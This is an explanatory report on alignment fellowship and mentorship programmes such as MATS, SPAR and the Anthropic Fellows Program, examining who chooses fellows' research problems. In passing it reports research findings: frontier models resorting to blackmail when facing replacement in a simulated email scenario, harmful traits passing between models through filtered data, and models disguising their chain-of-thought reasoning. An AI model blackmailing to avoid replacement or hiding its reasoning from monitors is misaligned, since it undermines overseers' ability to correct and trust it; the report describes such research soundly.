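# Fellowship and mentorship programmes as producers of alignment research since 2025

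## What the programmes are and what it means to set a research agenda

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers look for an unwanted behaviour, such as deception, in a language model, or deliberately introduce it to create a "model organism". They then test ways to detect the behaviour or train it out.

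Since 2025, a large amount of alignment research has come from people on short fellowships. A fellow joins a programme for a fixed term, usually two to six months, and does a research project under a mentor, an established researcher who in most cases works elsewhere. Some programmes call fellows "scholars", "participants" or "mentees". Two of the main programmes belong to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic has run one since 2025, and OpenAI started another in September 2026. Nonprofits run the rest, which are independent in that no lab organises them, though many of their mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

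That mixture makes it hard to tell who decides what the fellows study. They may be working on problems that the labs would not have worked on, or doing the labs' own research from outside the labs.

### What a fellow receives

The most important thing a programme provides is a mentor. MATS, a nonprofit whose initials once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, tells fellows on its *Summer 2026* page to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, with messages in between. It sorts fellows into streams, which each work on a shared agenda under one or more mentors. Fellows also get a living stipend and a budget for compute, the processing time needed for experiments on language models. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship that offers API credits, which pay for use of its models through the interface for outside developers, but excludes access to its internal systems.

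Most programmes also give fellows a desk among people doing similar work. LASR Labs and Pivotal both place their fellows at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a co-working space. The nonprofit Constellation runs its Astra Fellowship at its research centre in Berkeley, which also has room for OpenAI's fellows.

The research manager, a member of the programme's staff, keeps the project moving while the mentor supplies the expertise. At MATS, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week to help with strategy, obstacles and coordination. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), was only beginning to hire for this role in autumn 2026.

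Finally, a fellowship has a deadline. MATS fellows traditionally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium. LASR teams have twelve weeks to write and submit a paper, after one week comparing projects. SPAR closes each round with an online Demo Day. Fellows whose projects need longer can often apply for a funded extension, which lasts 6 to 12 months at MATS and up to 6 months at Pivotal.

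SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* says that mentees gain experience and guidance, while mentors "get assistance with their projects". This wording implies that the projects belong to the mentors.

| Programme | Organiser | First round | Length | Hours | Latest published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | MATS (nonprofit) | Trial in late 2021 | 10–12 weeks | Full time | 120 planned, summer 2026 |
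| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic (frontier lab) | March 2025 | 4 months | Full time | No cohort figure; over 200 fellows in total |
| LASR Labs | Arcadia Impact (charity) | 2023 or earlier | 13 weeks | Full time | 39 across 2025 |
| SPAR | Kairos (nonprofit) | Before Kairos took over | 3 months | Part time, 5–20 hours a week | Over 500 expected, autumn 2026 |
| Astra Fellowship | Constellation (nonprofit) | Before 2026 | 5 months | Full time | No figure |
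| Pivotal Research Fellowship | Pivotal | Before 2026; 129 alumni from seven cohorts | 9 weeks | Full time | About 25, summer 2026 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI (frontier lab) | September 2026 | Just under 5 months | Not stated | No figure |

The sizes in the last column are not directly comparable. Five hundred people giving SPAR 5 to 20 hours a week work the same hours as roughly 60 to 250 full-time researchers. The 120 that MATS planned was also slightly high. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an internal MATS analysis of that summer's admissions, lists about 2,200 applicants, about 120 offers and 108 acceptances. The only recent total for LASR covers a whole year and comes from a job advertisement, Arcadia Impact's *Operations Associate* (2026), which reports that 39 participants produced nine papers. Some people also take part in more than one programme, so adding up the column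 would count them more than once. Pivotal, for example, lists the Anthropic fellowship among the places its alumni have gone.

### Growth since 2021

MATS began as a trial by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, with the researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (victor-w, 2021), published in December 2021 when the trial was six weeks old, describes its aim as getting more people to work on alignment theory. The first full-scale cohort, described on MATS's *Summer 2022* page, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and MATS planned to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Theory is now one of seven MATS tracks, which also include empirical research, policy and security. In 2026 MATS moved to three fellowships a year, with its first autumn cohort running from 28 September to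 4 December.

Over those four years the number of fellows roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentors rose fourteenfold. On paper, many more people can now propose a problem, but the totals don't show how unevenly fellows are spread among mentors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who works on interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings), has supervised about 60 MATS fellows. MATS put the programme's total at just over 500 researchers before that summer.

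Anthropic's programme started later and grew faster. In the year before it launched, the company's researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. Anthropic then announced a pilot that planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months from March 2025. Anthropic reported that more than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026. By then, the term had shrunk to four months.

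SPAR started among student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford, and one of its early rounds opened with 18 projects. Kairos took it over during its fifth round. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 80 that autumn, when it had places for over 200 mentees. For spring 2026 it advertised more than 130 projects, which it called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to date. About 45 of those were on policy and governance and 11 on biosecurity, so the total overstates how much alignment research SPAR produces. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the round after spring 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

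In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's scarcest resource was no longer researchers but people who could run organisations and projects. Some people who hire researchers may disagree. But if researchers have become easier to find, what the new ones work on matters more than it did when MATS had 31 fellows.

### Four decisions that make up an agenda

Setting a research agenda means making at least four decisions: which problem to study, which method and model to use, what counts as a good result, and what happens to the work afterwards. It is unusual for one person to make all four on a fellowship.

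A programme can set a broad research area or a specific problem. OpenAI's announcement named priority areas such as robustness, privacy-preserving safety methods and the oversight of agents, each wide enough for hundreds of questions. Anthropic's mentors pitch specific projects, which leaves fellows much less to decide, although they choose among the pitches and shape the project with their mentor. LASR Labs devotes its first week to the skill of choosing a question, because "which question you choose to work on is itself a research decision". Participants practise that skill on a handful of projects that someone else has already selected, and then say which they prefer.

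The choice of method can determine whether a project finds anything. In one project from the Anthropic programme, on what the fellows called subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student this way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. The effect appeared only when the two models shared the same base model. A team that had used models with different bases would have found nothing and might reasonably have dropped the question.

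Access also limits the choice of method. A fellow with API credits can test a commercial model in a simulated scenario. Anthropic's fellows did this when they gave 16 frontier models control of email accounts in fictional companies to see how they behaved when facing replacement. But examining how a lab trained a model, or testing one it has not released, requires the lab's cooperation. Labs can also influence methods by giving tools away. Anthropic's fellows released open-source software for drawing attribution graphs, which partly reveal the internal steps a model takes to reach an output. Outside researchers can now use the software to study their own questions on any model it supports, but in doing so they adopt a particular view of what an explanation of a model should look like.

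What counts as a good result depends partly on the format a programme expects. LASR expects an academic paper, while OpenAI will accept a benchmark or a dataset, and Pivotal a policy brief. It also depends on who judges the work. In the "megastream", the largest group of MATS streams, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions on its milestones, and so has the largest say in whether an experiment is convincing enough to build on. Arthur Conmy's MATS stream has a more explicit test, which evaluates interpretability techniques on safety problems and compares them with baseline methods. When a team submits to a conference, anonymous reviewers also judge the work, and they may have no connection with the mentor or the mentor's employer.

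The last decision concerns follow-up. A fellow's project ends after a few months, usually with loose ends, and its influence depends on whether anyone funds more of the work, hires the fellow or uses the result. Someone could therefore steer the field by choosing which results to follow up, even if fellows were entirely free to pick their problems. MATS decides on extensions using the mentor's evaluation and its own review of the proposed research, and has recently accepted about 80% of applicants. A lab, unlike a programme, can also build the result into its products. One Anthropic fellow worked on blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) after seeing only a few examples, and the company made the method a key component of the ASL-3 safeguards it applies when deploying models.

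Different people often make these decisions. The mentors of one MATS cybersecurity stream tell applicants that they will assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom", so the mentors choose the problem and the fellows choose much of the method. SPAR notes that some of its mentors take part in a personal capacity, so a mentor's employer is weak evidence of who set a project's agenda. A project led by a Google DeepMind employee, for example, may be unrelated to the company's priorities.

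MATS has created a separate scheme, the Residency, for people who bring their own research agenda. It takes up to 30 people a year, a small intake compared with the fellowships. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) describes it as a salaried post of 6 to 24 months for researchers pursuing their own long-term plans with a high degree of independence.

### Three readings of the same growth

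If problem choice has moved away from the frontier labs, the programmes' rules should let fellows, or mentors with no lab affiliation, originate a good share of the projects. Project lists should contain many questions with no counterpart in the labs' published priorities. Money, compute and models should be available without a lab's consent. The questions behind individual studies should first appear outside the labs, with a lab noticing them later if at all, and alumni should be able to keep working on them at a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. One case from Astra fits this pattern, though it comes from forecasting rather than alignment experiments. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through the fellowship, on a scenario that became *AI 2027*. Lifland and Dean later co-founded the AI Futures Project, where both still work.

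On a second reading, the labs still set the agenda, and more people in more places carry it out. If so, lab staff should propose the projects and fellows should choose among them, and the topics should match what the labs had already said they wanted. Labs should also supply the inputs that nobody else can, use the best results and recruit the best people. Anthropic's account of its own programme partly fits this reading. It says its fellows work on some of its highest-priority safety questions, and it justified the pilot partly on the grounds that outside talent had sped up progress on its own safety priorities. But it also cited the value of diverse perspectives, which would be hard to reconcile with fellows who only carry out its agenda. The independent programmes are a harder test. If their mentor lists would look much the same without lab employees, the labs are not defining the work.

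Results that embarrass the labs are weak evidence that fellows are independent of them. Fellows have published such results, including the finding from the email experiment that models from several companies resorted to blackmail. But Anthropic wants demonstrations of this sort and presents the study as an example of what its fellows do, so an embarrassing result can still fit a lab's agenda.

The third reading is that a single network of mentors across labs and nonprofits, rather than two sides, may be setting a shared agenda, with the employer making little difference. There are signs of such a network. At the start of each MATS round, Anthropic runs a pitch session for the megastream, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research (a Berkeley nonprofit) and other organisations present projects they would like to see done. Constellation runs Astra and collaborates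 on the fellowships of both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose mentors also appear on Astra's list. Aryan Bhatt, a former Astra fellow, now leads a team at Redwood and mentors Astra fellows. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is also an Astra mentor, and Kairos thanks her for helping to shape its expansion strategy.

If the network is what matters, the same names should recur across programmes, and lab-run and independent fellowships should offer similar topics. Labs should take up nonprofits' questions as readily as nonprofits take up theirs, and people should keep working on the same subject when they change employers. Questions that nobody in the network finds promising should be missing from every programme, whoever runs or funds it. If the choice of problems had really been dispersed, some programmes should have taken up at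 least some of those questions.

Many observations fit more than one of these accounts. A lab employee mentoring on a nonprofit's programme could be delegating the lab's work or acting as one member of a wider circle, and two programmes might offer the same topic because one copied the other or because the topic is obviously important. Dates help distinguish the accounts better than affiliations do. Anthropic has published a list of recommended directions for technical safety research, and if a fellow's question was on it before the fellowship began, there is some reason to say the lab set the question. If a question entered the labs' lists only after a fellow had answered it, it passed from the fellow to the labs.

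## Programme rules: how mentors, fellows and projects are chosen

In most of these programmes, a mentor proposes the research problem and a fellow decides whether to work on it. Whoever chooses the mentors therefore has a large indirect influence on what fellows study. MATS has published an unusually detailed account of how it chooses mentors.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

More researchers want to mentor at MATS than it can support. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for about 223 fellows in total, but there were only about 80 places. MATS explained how it chose mentors in a post written mainly by Daniel Filan.

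The post describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS staff select advisors, advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their specific projects. Staff oversee every step. This is meant to produce sensible decisions even in research areas where no staff member is an expert.

Staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and took the 12 who were available. The 12 came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI labs, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Six worked on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to do harm). Six worked on some kind of interpretability. Only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals.

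Advisors mostly rated applicants in their own areas. They gave each applicant a score from 1 to 10, suggested a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, said how confident they were and declared any conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviews. MATS then looked mainly at the average scores. It generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or above, and accepted some between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it thought its advisors might share biases. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the advisors who specialised in them.

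MATS also made an exception for one late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so MATS gave the unfilled places to other mentors or to applicants on its waiting list. It finished with 77 fellows.

| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
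| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency (agent foundations, cooperative AI and related theory) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

MATS accepted applicants who proposed to supervise oversight or control work at about twice the rate of those who proposed interpretability, the area with the most applicants. Half the advisors worked on interpretability, so a shortage of specialists on the panel can't explain the difference. The interpretability applicants may have been weaker, or the advisors may have felt that the area already had enough people. Scores by area would help distinguish these explanations, but MATS did not publish them. The seven accepted interpretability mentors got more fellows each than mentors in any other area, which partly offset the lower acceptance rate.

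Whatever the reason, the advisors had changed the balance of the cohort's research before any fellow picked a project.

### The argument over anonymous advisors

MATS did not name its advisors at first. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, objected that the statistics about the advisors did not help people judge them. The commenter said people could tell very little about an advisor's judgement from knowing that the advisor had worked at a large lab or was interested in control. The commenter argued that if MATS wanted people to trust its criteria, it should be more specific or simply list the names, which would also make somebody accountable.

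MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the process to anonymous peer review, which lets reviewers be frank without fear of reprisals, and said the integrity of such a process depends on its editors, in this case the MATS team and its primary funders. The commenter replied that anonymous peer review is a fairly recent invention without a great record, and that the published figures still gave outsiders too little information to audit the process. The commenter suggested letting advisors choose whether to go public, as recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, already did.

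MATS later adopted something close to that suggestion and named ten of the 12 advisors; the other two had asked not to be named. All ten advised again for summer 2025, when 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS named five more advisors for that round. The original ten included Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Most of the ten worked outside the frontier labs.

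The list of names shows whose opinions MATS asked for, but outsiders cannot see how any advisor scored any applicant. They therefore cannot check whether, for example, lab employees preferred proposals that resembled their own research. Perez, Nanda and Shlegeris, who are on the list, also supervise MATS fellows. MATS said it disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves, which implies that some were candidates in the selection they were advising on. The process looks more like established researchers from labs and nonprofits deciding who else may mentor than like control by any one company.

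MATS said it would use a very similar process for summer 2025. It is unclear whether MATS used the same scores and cut-offs to choose the 100 mentors it planned for summer 2026.

### One fellow's route from application to project

Applicants to the Empirical track of MATS's summer 2026 programme fill in a general application in January, which MATS expects to take an hour or two. Those who pass the first cut can apply to as many streams within the track as they like. Over the next two months, they may have to take a coding test, complete a work test or do an interview, depending on the streams, and MATS may contact their referees. Successful applicants receive an offer and the name of their likely mentor by early April.

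Suppose her offer is from the megastream, the large group of mentors who share one application. She arrives in June without a project and attends Anthropic's pitch session in the first days. MATS then gives her about a week to try out the ideas she likes and find out which might fail quickly. She then submits her preferences, and in the second week she is on a project. The person who pitched it becomes her primary mentor, and other researchers can join as co-mentors.

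Hanna can also pitch her own idea. MATS does not explain what happens then, but the primary mentor is normally whoever pitched the project, so she would presumably have to persuade one of the researchers to adopt her idea.

To stay for the extension, she needs her mentor's endorsement and a good result in a double-blind review of her research plan and poster. This review is one of the few points where people other than her mentor judge the project.

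Hanna has made real choices, but nearly all of them were between options that other people had written. Her strongest influence over which problem she works on is that she can turn a project down. If no fellow wants a project, it may go undone that summer, so mentors have a reason to pitch projects that newcomers find worthwhile. She had far less of this power before she was admitted. cleverhack cites an estimate from May 2026 that the selective full-time programmes accept between 3% and 10% of applicants, and applicants facing those odds have good reason to present interests that match a mentor's.

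MATS added more central testing for the cohort starting in January 2027. In the winter 2026 round, applicants completed a pre-application and then applied directly to the streams they wanted. Everyone now takes a 20-minute reasoning test and writes two long answers. Those who advance in the Empirical track then take one or two standard assessments, covering technical skill and "research taste", before they can apply to a stream. Mentors then review, interview and rank applicants, and a matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own.

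Mentors still choose whom they want, but from a pool that MATS has already filtered. This may stop a single mentor's odd work test from excluding a good candidate. A standard test of research taste could also make fellows more alike, since anyone marking it needs a view of what a promising research question looks like.

Nanda's stream has a longer trial. For summer 2026, Nanda planned to admit about 32 people to a five-week online exploration phase and then take about eight of them into the main programme. Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, interviews people from the trial for his own stream when Nanda does not have room for them.

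### How much the mentor decides in other MATS streams

Hanna might have had much less choice, or somewhat more, in a different stream. In autumn 2026 MATS advertised a stream on scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers. The stream's two mentors, like those of the cybersecurity stream, said they would set the high-level direction. They said they did not yet know exactly what the project would look like by September, except that it would fit a research agenda they had already published.

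More commonly, mentors offer a choice of projects and let fellows suggest their own. The mentor of a summer 2026 stream on AI control offered to "propose several projects for you to choose from" but was also open to fellows' ideas. The Alignment Research Center, a small Berkeley nonprofit looking for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, pairs each fellow with a suitable mentor, and the two agree on a project that serves the centre's research goals and suits the fellow. In the agent foundations stream, the mentor, Abram, and the fellow discuss the current state of his research and the fellow's interests, aiming to settle on a topic by the second week.

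In autumn 2026, fellows had the most freedom in biosecurity. One mentor there gave them "wide latitude" to choose a project, including one the mentor had never considered, as long as the mentor agreed that it was useful and viable. Fellows could try several projects in the first week before choosing. The mentor offered strategic direction but refused to debug code. It makes sense that a mentor who won't be close to the technical work leaves more of it to the fellow, but we can infer little from this stream about alignment experiments, where mentors tend to bring their own technical programme.

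MATS says that fellows and mentors usually develop research directions together, with fellows becoming more independent over time. The individual streams partly match this description. Nearly all of them give the fellow some say in the research direction, but in nearly all of them discussion starts from the mentor's existing work.

In autumn 2026, MATS renamed the megastream the "Anthropic Stream" and began to call its supervisors "Anthropic mentors". It also dropped the sentence about researchers from Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitching at the opening session. The rest of the description of the procedure is almost word for word the same, and fellows can still pitch projects themselves. MATS gave no reason for the new name, which may only acknowledge that Anthropic staff were already running the session. But if researchers from other organisations have stopped pitching, Anthropic staff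 now propose most of the stream's projects.

### Other programmes

Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program get their research problems in almost the same way as fellows in MATS's Anthropic Stream. They choose among mentors' pitches within what Anthropic calls its "overall research priorities". The two programmes differ mainly in admission. MATS, a nonprofit, screens the applicants for its stream, while Anthropic admits its own fellows, at a rate of about 1.6% according to the estimate that cleverhack cites.

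Anthropic has been adding fellowships with narrower starting points. In May 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a group in the company that studies topics such as how AI spreads through the economy, published a list of research questions. Anthropic (2026) invited people to apply for a four-month fellowship to work on one or more of them with a mentor from the institute. The company drew up the list with its staff and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, and promised to revise it in response to feedback.

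A separate advertisement, Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is for philosophers, lawyers, economists and other specialists. It offers each of them a "concrete, scoped project" suited to their background, and also asks them to identify the main open problems in their own fields, such as the hard questions in contract law. Anthropic has already decided to use the answers to evaluate and improve how its Claude models reason about such questions.

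#### LASR Labs and SPAR

Participants at LASR Labs decide even less on their own, because they work in teams of three or four and each team writes one paper. LASR forms the teams after the opening week, and a participant whose favourite project is unpopular may have to work on something else. Applicants also know less in advance than they would at MATS. For the round beginning in January 2027, LASR closed applications in September and planned to announce the supervisors in the following couple of months, so people applied without knowing who would supervise them or on what.

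LASR's one condition on subject matter is that every project must aim to reduce existential risk and address a concrete threat model, meaning a specific account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. This rules out some exploratory theory, whoever proposes it.

SPAR gives mentees the least say over which problem they work on, though it may do the most to widen the group of people who can propose one. Mentors submit projects, SPAR advertises them, and mentees apply to specific projects. Each mentor writes the application questions and can accept any number of applicants, including none. SPAR promises mentors talent "to advance your research agenda".

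SPAR usually looks for mentors with research experience equal to that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so they need not be established figures. Senior graduate students, postdocs, academics and lab employees can propose any project within SPAR's areas, while junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to the research they already do. Someone could work on a mentor's problem at MATS one summer and recruit a SPAR team for a related problem of their own the next summer.

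This lets more people set research agendas, although earlier mentors have often trained them. The rule about staying close to existing research probably helps quality, since a junior mentor supervising an unfamiliar subject could waste several people's time. It also makes a former fellow's first independent project likely to extend their previous mentor's agenda.

#### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

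OpenAI has said less about how its fellows choose projects. It described the fellowship as support for "independent safety and alignment research" and promised close work with its mentors. It did not specify whether mentors would pitch projects, whether applicants would bring proposals, or who would decide if they disagreed. The first cohort runs until February 2027, so there are no finished projects yet from which to infer how projects are chosen.

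Press coverage focused mostly on the timing of the announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship on 6 April, hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved two teams, one working on the control of superintelligent systems and one on readiness for artificial general intelligence, and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. Farrow also remarked on the timing.

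The coincidence of dates is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive. The company had arranged workspace at Constellation and an application process, which almost certainly took more than a morning, though it could have chosen when to announce them. The Next Web raised a more substantial point about what the fellowship replaces. OpenAI had closed its superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI-readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The fellowship directs outsiders towards safety questions at arm's length without rebuilding any of those teams.

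This criticism complicates the case for giving fellows independence. A lab with fewer people setting a safety agenda may leave its fellows freer to choose their research questions, but it may also have fewer people who understand the results well enough to use them. In that case, the fellows' work would not affect the company's models, even though they had chosen the question themselves.

### PIBBSS and selection for original ideas

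People at MATS have discussed the drawbacks of choosing fellows to suit mentors. Ryan Kidd, one of its two executive directors, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024) that MATS selects people "to fit established mentors' preferences" rather than for their original research ideas. That year he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship that recruits experienced academics from outside computer science and supports speculative research.

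Kidd explained this by distinguishing two kinds of researcher. "Iterators" are good at pushing an experimental agenda forward, and most MATS fellows are Iterators. "Connectors" link exploratory theory with experiments and occasionally start a new way of doing research. Kidd thought a Connector needed 12 to 24 months of support, but MATS then lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. The programme also spent more of that time on scientific and engineering skills than on finding gaps in the field. He added that safety organisations rarely hire Connectors, but the few who succeed often build organisations around their ideas.

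His examples from PIBBSS covered very different subjects. Adam Shai had used computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to study what happens inside models. Martín Soto worked on a problem in decision theory, and Gabriel Weil on how tort law could make AI companies liable for harm. Kidd thought MATS's mixture of basic and applied research was the better strategy on its own. But since the labs and MATS already covered so much of the applied work, he saw value in funding ideas that both neglected.

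Kidd was arguing for a grant, so he had some reason to overstate the contrast. But he was describing a limitation of his own programme, and the stream rules from 2026 fit his description. He also feared that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, urged it to "embrace the weird" and asked it to publish how it selected people and research.

Several people from PIBBSS replied, including Nora Ammann, who co-founded it and led it until June 2024. She had not been entirely happy with the research from its first two years. She had seen intriguing theories lead nowhere because nothing forced their authors to make testable predictions. She therefore wanted experimental machine learning to make up roughly 10% to 15% of each cohort, and would have started to worry about losing the spirit of the programme if it exceeded 20%. She thought PIBBSS was most useful for developing very early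 ideas until they had enough evidence to win support elsewhere.

Lucas Teixeira, the research director, denied that PIBBSS had abandoned its founding aim of producing new concepts without pressure for short-term applications, though he favoured quick tests on existing AI systems. Adam Scholl asked whether PIBBSS would admit someone like Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, none of whom seemed to have relied on that kind of feedback. Teixeira thought it would, and doubted that Carnot or Shannon had worked without drawing on the practical engineering of their day.

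A PIBBSS mentor who works on interpretability pointed out that a programme that takes only the top tenth of applicants by competence is unlikely to get the tenth with the most varied intellectual backgrounds. PIBBSS could take people whom MATS would reject, and their work might differ from what MATS produces even on a mainstream subject. The point applies to every programme in this field, so as programmes become harder to enter, their fellows may become both more skilled and more similar.

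The two programmes' selection processes differed less than Kidd's contrast suggested. People who knew PIBBSS well read applicants' CVs and letters, then set work trials that included writing a research proposal, so reviewers saw applicants' own ideas before deciding. But Teixeira explained that mentors made the final decisions in the summer fellowship, and that choices for the programme's longer affiliateship reflected his team's research tastes. The fellowship lead that year agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS was not good at publishing its selection process, and wanted people outside AI safety to comment on it too.

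PIBBSS has remained a recognised alternative. LASR Labs listed it among similar programmes when it advertised for early 2027.

### Two residencies for experienced researchers

In August 2026 MATS opened applications for its Residency, which lasts at least as long as Kidd had thought a Connector needed. One of its three tracks, Incubation, is for people founding a new research agenda or organisation, not for those hoping to join or extend an existing agenda. MATS also promises to preserve residents' "intellectual ownership".

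The Residency has no results yet, since its first residents are due to start in early 2027. Applicants need a substantial body of work, so MATS gives the most freedom to people with a track record, and a newcomer with an unusual idea still has to find a mentor who likes it. The Bridge track is for experienced people moving into AI safety. The groups MATS suggests for it include its own alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", for whom an independent post would be temporary work before joining one.

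By early November, Anthropic was also advertising a residency for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and very senior engineers (Anthropic, 2026). Placements last six weeks to six months and pay at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. Applicants need no background in machine learning. The company argues that, as models improve, good AI research depends more and more on people who can "frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing", and that senior people from other fields often have this skill already.

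The residents will work on "problems outlined by Anthropic researchers", and Anthropic will match these problems to the residents' interests and backgrounds. Possible mentors include Perez, who helped MATS choose its mentors, and Evan Hubinger, MATS's first mentor.

There is a reasonable case for starting this way. A physicist who has never trained a language model can't easily tell which questions about one are important or have already been answered, and working on a well-chosen problem is a quick way to learn. Anthropic hopes that residents will go on to full-time AI research, at the company "or elsewhere", and they could set their own agendas then. But six weeks, or even six months, is a short time to learn a field and come to disagree with the people teaching it. Anthropic is recruiting these residents for their judgement about what is worth doing, but its own researchers will make most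 of those decisions during the placement.

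## Project lists: who the mentors work for and what they propose

Mentors propose most of the projects, so their employers are some evidence of whose problems the fellows study. MATS and SPAR have both published lists naming each project's mentor. Counting the projects on these lists shows how many come from lab employees, and in which subjects, but it can't settle who sets the agenda.

### The MATS posters of summer 2025

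The eighth MATS cohort, MATS 8.0, had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. It ended in August 2025 with a symposium, after which MATS (2025) put short project abstracts online, naming the fellows and their mentors.

The table below covers the 71 posters in that gallery. It leaves out ten spotlight talks and six remote presentations because those projects also had posters. Each poster counts once, in the track MATS assigned it and under the mentor's employer that summer. Only two posters name two mentors, Steven Adler and Girish Sastry in both cases. Both were independent, so each of those posters still fits in one column.

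The MATS gallery did not list employers, so the figures depend on matching names to the jobs those people publicly held. Someone repeating the exercise might put a few posters in different columns.

| Track | Posters | Frontier lab | Nonprofit | University | Government | Independent or other company | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
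| Evaluations | 14 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 11 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agency | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Governance and strategy | 8 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Security | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **71** | **31 (44%)** | **16 (23%)** | **9 (13%)** | **2 (3%)** | **8 (11%)** | **5 (7%)** |

Lab employees supervised 44% of the posters, nearly twice as many as nonprofit staff. The nonprofits include RAND, a research institute that does a lot of work for the US government.

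Three of the five doubtful posters belong to Tomek Korbak and Micah Carroll. Both moved to OpenAI during 2025, Korbak from the UK AI Security Institute and Carroll from the University of California, Berkeley. Counting these three as lab posters would raise the labs' share to 48%. The other two belong to Francis Rhys Ward, whose main affiliation that summer is unclear.

Lab employees' involvement in MATS varied widely by subject. They supervised 20 of the 32 posters in interpretability and in oversight and control, but none of the eight in governance.

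The result also depends on whether one counts mentors or authors. Of the 45 mentors named on the posters, 16 (36%) worked at frontier labs. Those 16 tended to have more fellows, and they supervised 44 of the 88 people named as authors, or half. The share of authors is probably most relevant to where new researchers learn what a good question looks like.

Nanda had eight fellows in this cohort. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, he wrote that five of them had arrived with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model. People so new to a subject probably get much of their taste in problems from their mentor.

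#### Different labs, and people who used to work at them

Google DeepMind employees supervised 17 of the 31 lab posters and Anthropic employees 14, although Anthropic is more visible because it runs the megastream's pitch session. No OpenAI employee supervised a lab poster. MATS had listed OpenAI among the mentors' employers when it invited applications, so OpenAI staff may have been among the 12 mentors who appear on no poster, or MATS may have been referring to Carroll.

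Six posters had independent mentors, all of whom had previously worked at OpenAI: Adler, Sastry, Richard Ngo and Alec Radford. Their projects had little in common. Ngo supervised two theoretical posters, one of them on mathematical foundations for agents that are coalitions of smaller agents. Radford's fellows studied how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during training. One of Adler and Sastry's fellows followed up on Anthropic's blackmail experiment, described earlier, by asking whether something similar happens when Claude writes code.

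#### One subject, several employers

Seven of the posters dealt with chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it, which works only if the model's real reasons appear there. One fellow tested whether models can control their chains of thought, and another got models to disguise their reasoning in realistic tasks that involved tools. A third project found that training a model only on its final outputs can make its reasoning harder to read.

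Google DeepMind employees supervised three of the seven posters. The other four mentors were Korbak, Carroll, Ward and Yiyou Sun of Berkeley. A reader who didn't know the mentors' employers would find it hard to guess which three posters came from the lab. This fits a shared network better than it fits labs handing out work, at least for a subject that interested nearly everybody in 2025.

Mentors' employers matter more for topics at the edges of the field. Mentors outside the labs supervised most of the posters on international agreements, data centre security and the theory of agency. Without those mentors, MATS would have produced much the same mix of language model experiments, but very little on how governments might restrain the companies that build the models.

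### Mentors who came back for winter 2026

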